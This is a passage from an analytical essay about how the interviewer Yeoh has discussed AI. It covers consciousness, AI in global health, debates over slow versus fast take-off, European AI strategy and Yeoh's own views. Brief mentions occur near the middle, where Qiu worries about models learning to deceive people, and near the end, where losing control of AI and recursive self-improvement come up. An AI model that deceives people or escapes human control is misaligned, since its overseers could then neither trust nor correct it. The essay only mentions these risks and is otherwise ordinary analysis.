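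The argument about consciousness has a similar gap. Varma says AI will be conscious because it obeys the same physics as the brain, but that is only a reason to think it could be. Rocks obey the same physics, and so does a brain under anaesthetic, which Varma himself uses as an example of a living brain without consciousness. Something about the arrangement of the atoms must matter, and he suggests that a brain is conscious because it turns many parallel processes into a single stream of experience. But an office printer also takes jobs from many computers and prints them one at a time. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the missing step the hard problem of consciousness, which the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Chalmers* describes as why the feeling that accompanies awareness exists at all.

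Yeoh suggested that an AI is conscious in practice if people can't tell it from a conscious being, and Varma agreed. This test is doubtful for chatbots, because they learn from human writing and can describe feelings whether or not they have any. It would also miss some animals. Varma believes that bees have something like emotions and that an octopus may have its own sense of humour, though neither could pass for a person.

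### AI in global health

By January 2026 Yeoh was asking about more immediate uses of AI. In *Deena Mousa* (Yeoh, 2026), he interviews Mousa, a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Mousa had spent part of the previous year looking into "AI for good", though the foundation had no programme in the area yet.

One of Mousa's worries was "AI washing", where charities add AI to their work because funders want to pay for it. A charity that already does good work may feel it has to include AI to qualify for a grant, even where AI adds little. Mousa put much of the responsibility on funders like her own employer, since they create the incentive.

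She also distrusted claims based on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. She imagined someone concluding from a test that AI could replace 87% of the people in a profession. A test leaves out much of what people do at work, she said, including rare situations that are very important to get right. She had written an essay about radiologists, who are still in short supply although AI is good at reading scans.

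She expected the gains to come from relieving shortages of skilled people. If AI saves a doctor a few seconds with each patient, the doctor can see more patients. Saving half a minute per patient would give a doctor with 60 patients a day an extra half hour. Many patients in poor countries have no radiologist, so an imperfect tool might be better than what they have now. In rich countries, people ask instead whether AI will replace radiologists. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, lists other uses that are beginning to appear, such as chatbots for new mothers and apps that advise farmers.

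Staff at Mousa's foundation usually estimate how much health or extra income each dollar buys, and convert both into a common unit to compare very different projects. They judge an AI project on the same measure as malaria nets, and give it no extra credit for using AI. Staff using this method would catch much of the AI washing, although Mousa didn't offer a formal test for it.

The weak point in her case is the comparison with having no radiologist. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people, ten of whom have a disease. It finds nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people, or about 50, so only nine of the roughly 59 people it flags are ill. A hospital with radiologists can check them all, but a clinic without any may treat 50 healthy people or send them on long, expensive journeys. AI could still be worth having, but its value depends on whether the rest of the health system can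 check its results and treat the people who are ill.

There was little evidence to settle this. Harvard's *Can AI Transform Global Health?* discusses a growing gap between how fast organisations are introducing AI and the evidence and staff needed to support it. In October and November 2025, the research organisation Rethink Priorities carried out a quick survey of AI in health, commissioned by Coefficient Giving. Its staff reviewed some of the literature and interviewed three experts, which is enough to suggest areas to investigate but too little to establish which uses of AI work.

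Yeoh asked whether all this meant moving fast and hoping not to break anything. Mousa was more cautious. She said that if models become much better within one to three years, a poor tool introduced now could destroy trust that would be hard to win back, even with a good one. In some countries, she added, people mostly know AI as something scammers use to send WhatsApp messages. "It's very hard to recover from a bad first date," Yeoh said. But waiting also means that patients who could have had a diagnosis this year won't get one.

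Mousa said in the overrated/underrated game that she wished existential risk from AI were "more evenly rated". She said it can seem like the only thing happening in the San Francisco Bay Area, while people in much of America barely discuss it. She thought universal basic income was slightly overrated for today's labour market but possibly underrated if AI disrupts that market, because there were few concrete proposals for how to respond.

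## July 2025 to October 2026: how fast AI will change the economy, and Yeoh's own views

On 2 July 2025 Yeoh sent his subscribers "AI Acceleration. Fast, slow and how will it impact GDP", his notes on a panel discussion about how quickly AI was changing and what that meant for the economy, safety and governance. The speakers included Tyler Cowen and Mike Webb. He returned to the subject on 20 July and framed it as a debate between slow and fast take-off. Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to transforming the economy. A fast one might last months or a few years, and a slow one could take decades.

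The two sides mainly disagree about how much of the economy can change as quickly as software does, even when they agree about how good AI is.

### Cowen's case for a slow take-off

Cowen made his case in a February 2025 essay. Part of his argument rests on cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take a rising share of spending. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in 1800, and a barber can't cut hair much faster than his grandfather did. Musicians' and barbers' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would find other work, so concerts and haircuts get more expensive relative to machine-made goods.

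This limits how much AI can raise growth. Suppose AI raises productivity by 10% a year in industries that account for 20% of spending. That adds about 2 percentage points to overall growth. But those industries' products get cheaper, and people spend more on things AI hasn't improved. Once those industries account for 5% of spending, the same 10% productivity gain adds only half a point.

Cowen also expects government and heavily subsidised sectors, which make up a large part of a modern economy, to adopt AI slowly because they face less pressure to change. A school that uses AI badly rarely loses pupils to one that uses it well. In his interview with Patel, Cowen called cost disease one example of a more general problem. When intelligence becomes plentiful, the other parts of the system limit it more, so extra intelligence is worth less.

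Tyler Cowen's best guess is that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. In Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, he gives the example of American growth rising from 2% to 2.5%, which he thinks would be enough to fix the country's budget deficit problems. After 20 years, the economy would have grown by 64% instead of 49%, making output about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. After 40 years, output would be about 22% higher. Cowen expects the largest advances to come from better science, which he thinks could take ten years or more in many fields.

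Yeoh had been thinking along these lines for some time. His *Tyler Cowen* (2023) has notes on a London lecture in which Cowen said AI would make routine office work and memorised facts less valuable, and carpenters, gardeners and personal charm more valuable. Cowen expected most of the gains to go to users and not to AI companies, since nobody talks about "Gutenberg the billionaire". In a much longer summary by GPT-4, which Yeoh also published, Cowen compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change how people worked, and expects a major transformation within 20 to 30 years.

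Cost disease is a good reason to expect less growth than AI's abilities suggest, but it doesn't imply a figure of half a point. In the example above, the answer depends on how quickly the share of spending falls and how many industries AI can improve.

### The case for a fast take-off

Patel objected that a farmer in 2000 BC could have named plenty of bottlenecks, yet growth became many times faster after the Industrial Revolution. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would have agreed that faster growth would take a long time. They would have been right, since it took more than 3,000 years. But the example also shows that bottlenecks can be overcome, and we can't tell from past delays how long the next one will last.

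Asterisk's 2023 debate *The Great Inflection* quantifies the disagreement. Tamay Besiroglu, who studies the economics of AI, gives a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of the tasks people do. Matt Clancy, an economist and one of Yeoh's earlier guests, gives it 10% to 20%. Ten years of 20% annual growth would produce roughly as much progress as 90 years at 2%.

The argument for such growth is that AI could multiply its own workforce. Raising and training a human researcher takes more than 20 years, but a company can copy an AI model in minutes if it has the chips. If AI can also design the chips and run the factories, extra output pays for more AI workers, which produce more output. Human economies haven't had this loop recently, because people in rich countries don't respond to higher incomes by having more children.

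How much AI speeds up the economy depends largely on how much work is left for people. Suppose a project takes a human team 100 days. If AI does 90 days' worth instantly, the project still takes ten days, so it goes ten times as fast. If AI does 99 days' worth, it goes a hundred times as fast. Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks, so an economy could look the way Cowen expects for years and then change very quickly. Slow growth now is only weak evidence against a fast take-off later.

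By late 2026, AI itself was clearly improving fast. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5% of them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% on the same benchmark. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, found that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

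The job market was changing much more slowly. Call centres are an obvious place to use chatbots, but Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) found that global employment in them was only 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. The Philippine industry association told The Straits Times that its firms had added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

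These findings are compatible. Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index come with instructions and files, so the test leaves out most of the meetings, regulations and reluctant customers that Cowen has in mind. But a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is hard to dismiss, and it gives people much less time to adapt than they had with electricity.

### Dan Wang on the missing middle

In April 2026 Yeoh discussed AI with Dan Wang, who wrote *Breakneck*, a book comparing China and America. In *Dan Wang*, Yeoh (2026) complained that Americans seem to talk mostly about catastrophe or a technological utopia, without much thought about economic bottlenecks. Wang agreed and said that Californian discussions of AI had "quasi-religious tones". He said AI safety there means stopping a "machine God" from torturing people for eternity. He wanted more attention to propaganda, low-quality content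 and what AI might be doing to teenagers.

Those are real problems, but Wang caricatured the safety work. Kanjun Qiu, who also lives in the San Francisco area, had told Yeoh three years earlier that she worried about models learning to deceive people. Researchers can test for such deception without holding any religious beliefs.

Wang said he would be pleased with a long period of 5% productivity growth. At that rate productivity doubles every 14 years, while an economy growing at Cowen's 2.5% takes 28 years to double. The middle ground between heaven and hell therefore includes very different outcomes, and Wang's version would be a much bigger change than Cowen expects.

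Wang asked how people in London talked about AI. Yeoh said they worried about bias and about whether AI would make purely utilitarian decisions. In the previous two or three months they had also begun to ask why Britain couldn't build enough power for data centres. He said the country had the technology but not the permits. Wang estimated that China adds one or two times Britain's entire energy supply every year, and wondered how London could stay a leader in AI if it couldn't build power lines.

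Yeoh expected Britain to fall behind over 20 to 30 years unless it fixed this. He hoped to see small nuclear reactors built next to smaller data centres, which he thought was politically unlikely but possible. He cared more about planning reform. British politicians can block a building even when it meets all the rules, and he wanted a zoning system like those in France and Germany, where a developer who follows the rules can go ahead.

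### "Europe 2031"

Yeoh returned to these bottlenecks in his interview with Alex Petropoulos, recorded in September 2026 and released in October. Petropoulos is chief of staff at the Arq Foundation, which studies how Europe should prepare for transformative AI. He and seven others wrote "Europe 2031", a story about what could happen if Europe does too little. In the transcript on Then Do Better, Petropoulos says Europeans misjudge how fast AI is moving, how important it will be and how well placed they are. In the story, each official does what seems sensible within the limits of their job, but Europe as a whole still fails.

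The authors chose fiction because they wanted people to "feel the AGI". They wrote it for the two or three thousand most influential people in a country, but many more read it. One mother wrote that she had a three-year-old daughter and asked what she could do to stop the story coming true.

Petropoulos called this method dark magic and said that only people who are very confident they are right should use it. Yeoh compared it with the campaign against slavery, which also began with a few people trying to persuade everyone else, and pointed out that a persuasive story can do a lot of damage if it is wrong. That risk is serious for "Europe 2031" because a frightened reader may not notice which parts are uncertain. Petropoulos said that the authors had changed some dates to keep readers happy, and advised people not to rely on any single prediction.

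The story predicts that America will restrict access to its AI. Petropoulos saw only a hint of this in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. The story also predicts a severe shortage of computing power. When Yeoh asked which prediction was most likely to come true and which was most likely to be wrong, Petropoulos named the shortage for both. Better models could push demand up further, but if cheap rockets made data centres in orbit practical, the ones Europe had built on the ground might no longer matter.

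Yeoh asked why Europe shouldn't buy American AI and become good at something else. Petropoulos replied that Europe will import American AI in any case, and that its other priorities depend on how quickly AI takes off. If AI develops slowly, like an ordinary technology, Europe mostly needs the economic reforms that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, recommended in his report on competitiveness. Those reforms take five to ten years to work. If AI moves faster than that, Europe needs some way to keep its influence in the meantime.

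One idea was for Europe to use its factories and industrial data to make things the Americans need, so that they have a reason to keep selling AI to Europe. Yeoh wondered whether Europe really had an advantage there, or whether American and Chinese companies would capture most of the value. Petropoulos replied that the solutions so far were, "to be honest, crap", and that he was planning a writing competition to find better ones. The idea only works if America can't easily buy the same things elsewhere. That is true of ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for producing the most advanced chips, but of few other European manufacturers.

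He had already given up one proposal, a publicly funded "CERN for AI" that would compete with the leading companies. He cited an estimate that catching up would now cost €780 billion, about four times the EU's annual budget. Europe would then have to pay for the next model without the income that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from their previous models. He now prefers public research in areas that would make Europe more resilient, perhaps through an agency like DARPA, which funds ambitious research for the American military.

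Yeoh's best challenge was about democracy. Europe is slow partly because it limits power and consults people, which is part of what Petropoulos wants to protect. Yeoh gave the example of a fire department that asks for room for its ladders. The request is reasonable, but if every interested party makes one, nobody can build anything. He suggested that Europe might need "a tiny bit less democracy" in order to defend democracy, and seemed to mean the need for every member state to agree. Petropoulos accepted the tension. He thought Europeans should decide which values matter most, though neither he nor Yeoh said which ones Europe should give up. He also thought towns with data centres should get some of the tax revenue, to avoid the backlash America has had.

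Petropoulos thought it would be foolish to rule out losing control of AI, but he believed people could still steer the technology towards good outcomes. He doesn't think about the fastest take-offs, because Europe couldn't do anything about them. That is a sensible way to choose projects, but his work therefore leaves out some of the most dangerous possibilities. He was encouraged that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had just talked about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) in her annual speech, though he would have laughed at the idea a year earlier.

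He expected AI to advance fastest in fields where a computer can check the answer. He was excited that AI had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Petropoulos was less sure about biology, where experiments and clinical trials still take time even if ideas come faster. He also complained that there were no good numbers on AI's effects on jobs or safety, and that many tests of its abilities were unreliable.

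### Yeoh's own views

Yeoh is generally an optimist, including about AI. In June 2025 he published a newsletter called "Why optimism" and another arguing that Britain still mostly works. He usually gives his views on AI during interviews, so he rarely develops them at length.

In January 2023 Yeoh told Qiu that longtermists overrate existential risk, but probably because everyone else underrates it. He said the truth was "somewhere in the middle" and gave no probability. He was talking about existential risks in general, not AI specifically.

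In September 2026, Yeoh talked to Petropoulos about two dangers: an AI too intelligent for people to control, and people using AI to do harm. He said the first sounds like science fiction to many people he knows, and he found the second more convincing because it doesn't require superintelligence. He was still "pretty optimistic". He said people who wanted to do terrible things could have done much worse in the past 10 or 20 years than they did, and he thought the complicated reasons they hadn't should still hold.

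This is not very reassuring. One likely reason is that few people have both the wish to kill thousands and the skill to do it, and Yeoh had just said AI gives such people greater capabilities at much lower cost. The argument also has no bearing on whether people could lose control of AI. He gave no probability for either kind of catastrophe.

Yeoh gave only one number, for recursive self-improvement. Petropoulos called it overrated, and Yeoh said a little of it was happening but put it at "probably 5%", certainly not above 50%. He didn't say what the 5% measured or what date it applied to. It seems low if his guesses earlier in the same conversation are right. On what he called a vibe, he had guessed that GPT-6 was already helping to train its successor, and that GPT-7 or GPT-8 would be able to invent new formal languages for mathematics.

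He is most optimistic about science, where he has some expertise. He told Qiu in 2023 that DeepMind's protein-folding work was like magic to someone who had studied the subject 10 or 20 years before, and that he found it both exciting and scary. In 2026 he thought people working on climate change were underestimating how much AI could help, while people in health were beginning to see it. But he didn't see how AI could remove the need to test drugs on humans. By his figures, trials take eight to ten years on average, and cutting that to six to eight should be easy. His view of bottlenecks is close to Cowen's, though he gives no growth forecast of his own in these interviews.

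Yeoh is less worried about jobs than many people are. In September 2026 he said it wasn't helpful for the public to concentrate on AI taking their work, and he expected people to keep an advantage in skills they learn by doing, such as carpentry. He acknowledged that many young people feel their chances of meaningful work are shrinking. He called universal basic income overrated, partly because recent small trials had disappointed him and partly because he thinks people find meaning in their jobs. In these remarks he doesn't say how many jobs he expects AI to replace, or what should happen to people who can't find another one.

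Yeoh, a playwright, thinks theatre is fairly safe from AI. He told Petropoulos that AI may speed up some of the writing, but that audiences care about the artist behind the work and won't find a machine's version as satisfying, even if it is just as good. He pointed out that chess is more popular than ever, although computers play it far better than people. But chess players still have human opponents and a human audience, while readers of much paid writing, such as advertising copy, don't care who wrote it. Yeoh admitted that few people make much money in theatre anyway. He also wants more hopeful fiction about the future, to balance stories like "Europe 2031".

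Yeoh has said surprisingly little about AI as an investment, given his job. In April 2026 he told Wang that every economy except America's had too little technology relative to older industries. In September he said prices for the things needed to make computing power were volatile but "still going crazy". He didn't say whether AI companies were worth what investors were paying for them.

On regulation, Yeoh mostly wants governments to remove obstacles to building homes, power stations and data centres, and to speed up clinical trials. When Petropoulos attacked taxes on computing power and proposed taxing consumption and land instead, Yeoh called this classical economics and moved on to the next question. He took no position in that interview on whether governments should restrict the most powerful models.
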